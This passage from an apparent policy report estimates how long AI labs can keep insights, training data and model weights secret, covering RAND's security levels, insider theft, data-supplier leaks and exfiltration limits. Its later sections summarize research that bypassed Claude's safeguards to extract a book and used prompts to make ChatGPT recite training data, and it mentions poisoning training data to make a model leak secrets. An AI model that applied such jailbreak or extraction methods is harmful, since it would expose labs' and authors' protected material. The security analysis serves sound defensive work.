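The ratings in the table are judgments based on RAND's definitions, and they show why it is hard to give an insight a single rating. The concept of a reasoning model was public from the day of release, but OpenAI could still hide which practice tasks it used and how it graded them. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe exists as code, as documents and in the heads of the people who wrote it, so it can leak in several ways. For this reason, they don't match particular defenses to particular kinds of insight.

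They also find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to keep secret. The central idea of the Transformer is among the most valuable in the field, yet it could have leaked through a single overheard phone call. A company therefore can't assume that its most important secrets will be too detailed to leak this way.

### How experts think insights get out

RAND's study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, relied partly on the judgment of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. The participants judged which attack methods were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker and which defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of scores to find where their proposed defenses were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts and searched the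 literature for real cases.

The study lists 44 methods of attack. RAND had already identified 38 of them in its work on weights, and the other six are specific to insights:

- drawing information out of employees in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- placing recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
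- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Most of these would be nearly useless for stealing weights, but a photograph of a whiteboard may be enough to steal an insight.

The experts rated getting secrets through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, down to a lone amateur with $1,000. They judged that an amateur could also exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Conversation worried the participants most. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly at conferences and dinners, and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Unlike a file transfer, a conversation normally leaves no record for a security team to check.

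AI tools have added another way for insights to leak. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The employee may not know that it came from a secret project.

These ratings describe what experts think is possible, so they can't show how often it happens. The panel also had much more expertise in security than in AI. Four participants were security engineers, four were security leaders and three specialized in human intelligence, but only one listed expertise in AI research. The group was therefore better placed to judge how a secret might leak than how soon another lab would find the same idea. RAND doesn't estimate typical times, and says only that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

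### Compartmentalization and its costs

A company can keep weights entirely on secured servers, but it can't do the same with insights because researchers need them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that complete isolation is possible. Their main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing secret work so that each person sees only the parts they need.

The five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and assumes that the company already protects its weights, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

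| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices and networks | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Need-to-know sharing, staff training, exit procedures | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, logged transfers, monitoring for unusual behavior | Noticeable |
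| 4 | Most routine operations by leading states | Separate encryption for each compartment, shielded rooms, strict travel rules | Likely to reshape how the company works |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Isolated facilities, vetted staff who each work in a single compartment | Security outranks convenience, even in an emergency |

RAND makes only a modest claim for the top level, which is that a company could plausibly say it would stop most such operations.

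The report illustrates this with Dr. Chen, a fictional researcher who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. With no compartmentalization, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop. At level 2, her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary without the recipe. At level 3, a cleared researcher prepares the summary, and software logs the transfer and flags it as unusual. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and each copy carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient.

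At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers write an answer inside a secure area, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it by hand to a meeting point. She eventually gets an answer, but because she can't see the recipe, she can't notice that a change to her data would make half of it unnecessary.

That kind of loss is hard to measure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so keeping them in exclusive compartments is particularly difficult. Level 4 also requires employees to report certain relationships, limits remote work to approved places and bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. Level 5 may require employees to live on site. Facilities and staff vetting can take years to set up. If vetting excluded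 foreign nationals, American labs would lose some researchers, including Chinese ones. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

The experts mostly agreed on the basic measures and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed over measures that would slow research, and over shielded rooms and soundproofing, which some cybersecurity specialists considered poor value and most participants with an intelligence background considered essential against a state. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security was expensive, but they disagreed over whether the secrets justified the expense.

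If security rules slow a lab's research by 10 percent, the lab loses a little over a month of progress each year. The rules extend its lead only if they delay rivals by more than that. This seems more likely for a major insight that rivals would need years to rediscover than for a trick they will find within a few months.

The benefit of compartmentalization depends heavily on how many people it keeps from learning the secret. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know it, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If 50 people know it, the chance is about 95 percent. The leak rate is only an illustration, and a spy will still try to recruit someone in the smaller group.

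The Manhattan Project faced the same trade-off. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. But at Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer held regular talks where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole problem. These talks probably helped them finish the atomic bomb, but they also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division, understand the design well enough to give the Soviet Union a detailed description.

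### When a secret leaks or someone steals it

The best-documented theft of AI trade secrets is by Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies at the time, one of which he was founding. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

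The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a network card that connects them, so their contents were closer to long-lived secrets than to short-lived ones. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned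 five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The ruling makes the case poor evidence of what Chinese intelligence can do and better evidence of what a careless insider can do. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Ding copied files for about 11 months and was first indicted almost two years after he began, and a professional would presumably have been harder to catch.

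Ding also left evidence because he needed to copy documents. A researcher who has learned a short insight can take it to a new employer without copying anything, and may not even think of it as a secret. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still applies, but a former employer would find it hard to prove that an idea mentioned in a meeting came from its own lab. Analysts can therefore learn very little from court cases about the theft of short insights, even though these cases are informative about the theft of larger secrets.

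GPT-4 may be an example of a small secret that leaked quickly. OpenAI declined to disclose the model's architecture when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By July, analysts were circulating a detailed description of a mixture-of-experts design. OpenAI never confirmed the description, but if it was right, the main features stayed secret for about four months after release.

### Working it out from the product

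OpenAI's o1 shows how much a release can reveal even when the company withholds the details of its method. OpenAI announced that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that performance improved when the model had longer to think, but it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, about three months after o1, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025.

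In a similar case from biology, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. Epoch AI reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. They had fewer resources than DeepMind but knew the problem could be solved.

Epoch AI compares an algorithmic breakthrough to the first four-minute mile. Once one lab has succeeded, others know it is possible and put more effort into repeating it. They can also see from the result which approaches deserve their limited computing time. A company can therefore keep every technical detail secret and still save its rivals months of doubt about what will work.

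These short times are useful estimates of how long an advantage lasted, but they don't show whether each rival worked everything out from the product. DeepSeek already had part of what it needed, because it had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. Gossip and hiring may have supplied other parts.

Counting from a product's release can understate how long an insight stayed secret. In November 2023, news reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. If that link is correct, OpenAI had the idea at least ten months before customers saw it, and about three more months passed before a major competitor released something similar. The project's existence leaked before o1's release, but apparently not enough of its content leaked for a competitor to release a similar model first.

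Sometimes a product is public for years before outsiders understand it. In the 1970s, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the American government adopted for general use. Its published design included tables of numbers that IBM had chosen to resist a code-breaking technique now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM kept the technique secret at the request of the National Security Agency. Academics studied the tables and wondered how IBM had chosen them, but nobody published the technique until 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described it about 16 years after IBM had found it.

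The tables showed the result of IBM's reasoning but not the reasoning. Many training methods are probably like this. A customer can see that a model writes good code, but not whether this came from better practice tasks, a better grader or more training.

### Independent discovery

Work at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, provides one of the clearest tests of how long an idea stays exclusive when nobody leaks it. With traditional ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate safely. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ showed that in principle they didn't have to. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. A few months later, another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

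The agency kept all this secret, but academics in the United States made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in November 1976. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method and became one of the most widely used ciphers in the world. GCHQ's work became public only in December 1997.

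| Secret | Found inside GCHQ | Found by academics | Time exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | January 1970 | Published November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| Cocks's method | November 1973 | Spring 1977 | About 3.5 years |
| Williamson's method | Early 1974 | Published November 1976 | Less than 3 years |

GCHQ therefore concealed its discovery for nearly 28 years but had exclusive knowledge of the general idea for less than seven. For the last two decades, the secrecy protected only the fact that Britain had been first. Checking for leaks would not have revealed this loss of exclusivity, because the same mathematics had been published without any leak from GCHQ.

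An AI insight would probably stay secret for less time than a cryptographic one did in the early 1970s. Few academics worked on cryptography then, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers now work on the same few problems in AI. However, some AI insights can be confirmed only in a large training run, while a mathematician can check a new cipher with very little equipment. A researcher with few chips may therefore have the right idea and abandon it.

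The British case may not be typical, because historians can study only the secrets that came out, not those that governments still hold. Some ideas stay secret much longer, even with many capable people looking at the evidence, as differential cryptanalysis did for 16 years.

### What silence gives away

Secrecy can itself be a clue. After the discovery of nuclear fission became public in early 1939, physicists published a great deal about it. In 1940, American scientists began holding back papers that might help Germany build a weapon. Early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals and found that articles on fission had almost disappeared, and that the leading physicists who used to write them no longer appeared. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

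It isn't clear how much difference his letter made. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on bomb research since 1941, and the Soviet government had more than one reason to act. But Flyorov's conclusion was right, and he had reached it without any secret information.

Withholding publication still kept some useful findings secret. In 1940, Enrico Fermi's team found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the measurement. German physicists later measured graphite that was probably impure, got a worse result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but the policy may have hidden a useful fact from Germany even as it helped to reveal the American project to another country.

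AI companies now publish so little about their methods that silence reveals less than it did in 1942, but a sudden change would still be informative. If a group of researchers who had published regularly on one topic all stopped within a few months, a rival could reasonably guess that they had found something and would know where to look, though not what they had found. To avoid this, a lab has to keep publishing harmless work on the topic or restrict publication across a whole field before anyone makes a discovery in it.

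### Which ending comes first

A secret lasts only until the fastest of these routes succeeds. If each route has a steady chance of succeeding in any given month and they are independent, the expected life of the secret is:

Expected life = 1 ÷ (1/L + 1/P + 1/D)

L is the average time until the secret leaks or is stolen, P is the average time until someone works it out from a product, and D is the average time until someone discovers it independently.

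Suppose L and D are both 24 months. While the company keeps its model in-house, outsiders cannot study it, so the middle term is zero and the secret lasts 12 months on average. If the company releases a product from which rivals could work out the insight in about four months, the secret's expected life from that point is three months.

If the company could stop every leak, the in-house secret would last 24 months instead of 12, but the one visible in the product would gain only about two weeks. Security against spies therefore helps most with insights that don't show in a product, or that the company hasn't yet put into one. The numbers are invented, and the routes aren't independent, since a rumor can speed up both reverse engineering and discovery. But the ranking would hold for most plausible values.

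Judging roughly from the historical cases, an insight whose effects customers can see normally seems to give a few months of advantage after release, and seven months would be a good result. An insight that is invisible from outside might stay secret for one to several years if few people know it and rivals aren't already close to finding it. The evidence for the longer estimate is much weaker, because the cases come mostly from cryptography and the public rarely learns about AI secrets that are still being kept.

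### Having the idea and being able to use it

These estimates describe when a rival learns an insight, but using it may take much longer. People who write down a method leave out details, sometimes because they don't realize the details matter. Sociologists call this unwritten knowledge tacit knowledge. Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s and found that none succeeded using written sources alone, and that those that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already made one work.

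The history of the atomic bomb suggests the same. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a copy until August 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it needed more than five years to reach its first test. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years. Tacit knowledge was only part of the reason, because both countries also had to build reactors and obtain plutonium. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet program one to two years, a large gain but much less than having the whole program would have provided.

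Chips constrain AI development much as plutonium constrains nuclear weapons development. Even if a lab understood a competitor's method on the day of release, Epoch AI estimates that its new training run might take three months. The lab would also need experiments to learn what works on its own systems. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying ideas were enough, they could skip most of those experiments.

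A good leak can reduce this work because it may include what failed. In analyzing their workshop, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed knowing what does not work as one part of an insight's value. Failed experiments rarely appear in papers and never in products. An engineer who can tell a new employer which approaches to avoid may save it more computing time than one who brings the final recipe.

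Tacit knowledge may protect AI less than it protected lasers or bombs. Stolen code will run if the thief has suitable hardware, whereas someone with a laser diagram still has to build the laser. AI coding tools can also turn a brief description into a working program, which makes an engineer's practical skill less scarce. And a company that lacks experience can hire people who have it. The protection is greater when the stolen material depends on unusual equipment. Much of what Ding took concerned chips that Google designs for its own data centers, so a company using other chips would have had to redo a good deal of the work.

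## Judging whether curated data can be hidden

A lab's training data is worth guarding, as is its knowledge of what to train on. People outside the lab produce much of this data, but rarely its training methods. Curated data ranges from web pages that anyone can download to legal exercises that a lawyer wrote for a single customer, so whether it can be kept secret has to be judged separately for each kind.

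### Six kinds of training data

*The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), estimates roughly how much data each stage of training takes. Pre-training takes trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, takes millions of curated examples. Reinforcement learning takes millions of tasks with solutions, or interactive environments where the model can practice. The other entries in this table are rough judgments.

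| Kind of data | Who must handle it | Size | Could a rival rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | The lab's own data team | Tens to hundreds of terabytes (TB) | Mostly, if it knows how to filter |
| Licensed collections | The lab and the seller | Varies widely | Usually, by buying the same or similar material |
| Expert-written examples | Suppliers and thousands of contractors | Gigabytes | Yes, with money and time |
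| Graded practice tasks | The same people, plus software engineers | Gigabytes or more | Yes, but good graders are hard to make |
| Users' conversations | Product teams, sometimes contractors | Very large and growing | No, but it can collect its own |
| State-held data | Government agencies and approved firms | Varies widely | Often not |

State-held data is probably the most exclusive kind. ARI notes that China built a national database of genetic and medical records for its researchers and requires approval before many sensitive datasets leave the country. But medical records help a biology model much more than a general one. Even public web text is a little exclusive, since many Chinese websites block foreign visitors or require a Chinese phone number.

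American labs also have more trouble than Chinese labs hiding what they train on, because copyright holders sue them more often. ARI counted at least 47 such lawsuits against American companies and about five against Chinese ones. In one American case, a judge's public ruling in June 2025 described how Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books.

### The recipe and the file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count data strategies, such as new ways of cleaning or curating data at scale, as algorithmic insights. They treat raw datasets as an input, like compute. This division makes sense for security because a strategy can leak in conversation, while a thief has to copy a dataset to steal it.

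*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a valuable recipe for curating data can be short. The team started with 240 trillion tokens of public web text and removed junk and duplicates. They then used a small program to score each remaining page by its resemblance to examples of clear answers and explanations, and kept roughly the top tenth, about four trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on part of that dataset, did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on a broad set of tests, using less than a sixth of the training compute.

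A researcher could explain the scoring idea in a sentence, and a rival with the same public pages could then build a similar dataset. Copying the finished dataset would mean moving roughly 16 TB, at about four bytes per token. At the same size per token, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would take up around 130 TB and take 12 days to send over a one-gigabit connection. Expert-written data costs the most per word but is the easiest to steal, because a million examples of 10 kilobytes each would take 80 seconds to send over the same connection.

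A stolen dataset also reveals part of the recipe, since the thief can study what the owner chose to include, though not what the owner tried and rejected.

### Graded practice tasks and what they cost

A graded practice task gives the model an instruction, a setting to act in and a grader that scores the result. For example, the instruction could be to refund a certain order in a copy of an online shop, and the grader could be a program that checks whether the correct refund appears in the shop's records.

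Most work outside coding and mathematics can't be checked automatically, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for it, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging an answer. Each task took hours.

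By 2025 each of the leading labs was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025). Mercor, an American supplier of expert data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from model developers. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, as reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Spending on practice tasks alone is less certain. AllMind's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents* mentions a report that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on them.

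An outsider can therefore estimate the size of a lab's data effort from its suppliers' accounts, but the accounts don't show which skills the lab was paying for.

China is building its own data suppliers. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was discussing a $2.5 billion valuation with investors including Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of how a user worked through a task, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work process.

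Money doesn't guarantee good data, though. According to 虎嗅网, developers have started testing whether purchased data improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. Even leading developers find it hard to build good graders. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, after it checked 138 problems that models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. A rival can hire lawyers and programmers, but it may need many failed attempts to learn which tasks and graders work.

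### Suppliers that serve competing labs

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. 凤凰网 describes a writer who had to install monitoring software and never learned whose model she was training, because managers called the customer only "the client". This crude compartmentalization hides the customer from the worker, but she still sees her tasks and criteria. Her next project was to assess real users' conversations with a chatbot, so contractors can see even those.

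An annotation company knows much more than its workers. Hovde explains that these companies often help labs design the systems that feed data into training, and can learn which capabilities a lab is trying to improve. A company with several customers can compare their plans.

Labs take this risk seriously. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, another large supplier, for about $14 billion in 2025. Google then planned to leave Scale because rival labs worried about leaks, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*.

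The same American suppliers sell to Chinese labs. Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending with these suppliers at about $500 million a year. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces the figure to two entrepreneurs in the business, who relied on market estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives, so it is fairly uncertain. It covers data work in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* found no separate estimate for practice tasks. The figure averages about $83 million per lab, roughly a twelfth of what Hovde reports for a leading lab, but it excludes what Chinese labs spend within China.

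Roko's Basilisk estimates that Chinese labs provided about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which would be between $6 million and $12 million. Another supplier, AfterQuery, earns at least $50 million from Chinese customers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is planning an office in Asia to win more clients, including Chinese developers.

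Mercor's competitors have attacked these sales. Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, writes that Scale AI refuses to sell to Chinese labs because training data shows where American capabilities are heading. Scale would gain if customers left Mercor, but the argument is reasonable, and it also applies to what Chinese labs reveal when they request data. Tencent prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, and any American supplier that received it learned something about Tencent's priorities.

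A supplier can sell to both sides without handing one customer's data to another. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. It is harder to stop a supplier from reusing what it has learned about writing good tasks, because most of that know-how is in its managers' heads.

### Leaks from suppliers

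On March 30, 2026, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 TB of data from Mercor. The company confirmed a breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another group had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. Samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and secret projects remained unconfirmed.

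Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, gives the alleged price as $1 million for nonexclusive use. Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, so if the haul contained a large share of its datasets, a buyer would have paid less for them than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. The 4 TB figure is weak evidence of whether it did, because the video interviews that Kannegieter lists among the material allegedly stolen could fill most of the space, while a million written examples would need only a hundredth of a terabyte.

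Meta paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. Mercor's annualized revenue still reached $2 billion in June, so its other customers either considered the damage tolerable or had no better alternative.

Another leak required no hacking. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages of customers' project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. Instructions for annotators mostly reveal how to produce a dataset rather than its contents, and they show what a lab considers a good answer.

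Old training tasks lose value to a leading lab once its models solve nearly all of them, because the models then learn little from more training on them. The tasks remain useful to a follower whose models still fail at them. A lab may therefore underestimate the damage from a leak if it considers only what the tasks are still worth to itself.

### Recovering training data from a finished model

A model can also leak its training data by repeating it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated 600,000 pieces of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and used statistical signs of memorization to pick out 1,800. Of these, 604 were unique passages memorized from the training data.

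In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its normal chat style and sometimes recite training text. They compared the output with about 9 TB of public web text and counted a match only if at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 unique passages. They estimated that a bigger budget could yield about a gigabyte of training text, which would be less than a thousandth of one percent of a dataset the size of DeepSeek's.

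Famous texts can be extracted much more completely, partly because many copies of them are online. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. They got only 4 percent from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

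These experiments matter a great deal for copyright but less for a national lead, since a rival can already get a copy of Harry Potter. Tests on closed models can also miss secret data, because researchers usually confirm a match by finding the passage in a copy they already have. A rival would have a similar problem, because it couldn't easily tell a real training example from one the model had invented.

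*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero and colleagues, 2025) is more worrying for a lab with expensive data. The team used models whose post-training data was public so they could check their results. They prompted the models to produce examples and compared these with the real data by meaning instead of exact wording. They estimate that exact matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they found. They then trained a base model on the recovered examples, which gave it a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

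This attack relied on full control over the model's input, which a developer can restrict in a closed service but not in a released model. Graders should be safer than the tasks, because a grader usually runs as a separate program and the model isn't trained to write its code. A rival that recovered many questions and answers this way could still have to build its own graders. It could also skip recovery and train on the model's answers to new questions.

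### Whether algorithmic progress is mostly better data

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han have argued that most pre-training progress comes from data. Standard measurements can't show whether this is true, because they count better data as algorithmic progress. Researchers could test it more cleanly by training one model design on datasets from different years, and then training designs from different years on one dataset.

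Evidence up to 2023 suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their reconstruction of efficiency gains, which fell short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. If better data explained the whole shortfall, it would account for about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But their analysis ends before labs began spending heavily on practice tasks. Kannegieter considers expert datasets a large reason why models kept improving after labs had scraped most of the web.

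Even if the claim is true, better data depends partly on the other components. Labs use strong models to filter web pages and write exercises, and a model needs a lot of compute to attempt millions of practice tasks. A lab with more chips can therefore make more good data and get more out of it.

If data provides half of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, again on a logarithmic scale, it raises efficiency about 1.7-fold a year. A rival limited to year-old data, but equal in everything else, would then be about two and a half months behind at the fastest growth rate. If outside suppliers provided half of the improvement in data, about five weeks of that lead would come from companies that also sell to the rival. That is much less than the nine months or more that a sevenfold advantage in compute gives, but the effect could be larger in particular fields. Some industry analysts believe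 that American practice tasks contributed heavily to Chinese models such as Kimi K2 Thinking.

Labs that guard their own recipes closely could still lose this part of the lead through a supplier with weaker security. Kannegieter proposes government help with suppliers' security, and Hovde wants mandatory government review of foreign investment in them. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that Representative Michael McCaul would go further and bar companies from government contracts if they help Chinese military-linked firms build AI. A ban on sales would also send more Chinese money to suppliers such as UniPat. 虎嗅网 puts China's data companies six months to a year behind their American counterparts in fundraising. If the quality of their data lags by about as much, a ban would probably delay Chinese labs by a year at most.

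## Judging whether model weights can be guarded

Training uses a lab's chips, methods and data to produce a single file of weights. Nobody can detect that file from a distance, because it needs no building of its own and draws no power until someone runs the model. A lab can therefore hide a finished model far more easily than the data center that trained it. But anyone who copies the file immediately has the model.

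A lab can't keep its model's weights in one secure place, because to answer requests it has to load a copy onto every group of chips that runs the model. Other companies often own those chips. If Anthropic runs its models at Colossus 1, for example, copies of its weights are in a building that belongs to SpaceX, one of its competitors.

### How long a copy takes

The size of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bytes for each one. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is:

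Transfer time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

Transferring one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 2 hours at a gigabit per second.

| What leaves the lab | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of text | 3 kilobytes | 0.0002 seconds | 0.00002 seconds |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
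| A million expert-written examples | 10 gigabytes (GB) | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| A trillion weights | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2 hours |

A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights because they take up as much space as 330 million pages of text. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB can leave a data center, a thief can't send out more than 10 GB, however clever the attack. Such a limit can't protect an idea, which may fit on a single page, because a limit strict enough to stop one page would also stop every email.

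Suppose a held-back model has 1,000 users, who each receive 100 pages of text a day. That totals about 300 megabytes a day. If the hardware limits output to that amount, a thief who somehow took the whole allowance would need about nine years to extract a terabyte of weights.

The raw file size overstates the protection, because a thief can shrink the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model still worked well after 16-fold compression. For a file that already uses one byte per weight, that would be roughly eightfold, which would cut the nine years to about 14 months. Even so, a lab with a 1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day would have a better than 98 percent chance of noticing it before the thief finished.

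A popular product is much harder to protect this way. If 100 million customers each receive ten pages a day, the lab must send out 3 TB of text daily, the size of three copies of the file. The lab can set a separate limit for each group of servers and compress the answers before they leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text compresses better than weights, so compression lets a lab tighten its limits without cutting off customers. It also sketches a design in which the strongest model gives only very short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full reply.

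Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Some experts whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 study of model weights considered such limits extremely useful and easy on legitimate users, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely harm the service. Network limits also don't stop an insider from copying the weights to a pocket-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte.

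### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 study drew on 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop. RAND later defined levels for algorithmic insights by the same kinds of attackers, but with different defenses.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds for weights | Independent layers of defense |
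|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Basic encryption, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; monitoring of copies | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software through which staff can use the weights but not easily copy them | 2 |
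| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage; limits on output built into the hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much a state wants the model. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but mount only a handful of the SL5 type. A lab may never face an SL5-type operation if its model is ordinary, but it becomes a more likely target if no rival can match or even try out its model. The level of security a lab needs therefore rises with its lead.

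Strong defenses in one area don't make up for weak ones in another. A lab might guard its main servers perfectly and still have its weights stolen because an engineer left a copy somewhere less secure.

The experts mostly agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy it reduces this conflict.

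### Where the labs stand in 2026

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that labs don't publicly state their security level (SL). Lisa Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with labs on security. In May 2025, she estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3. She thought that a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind.

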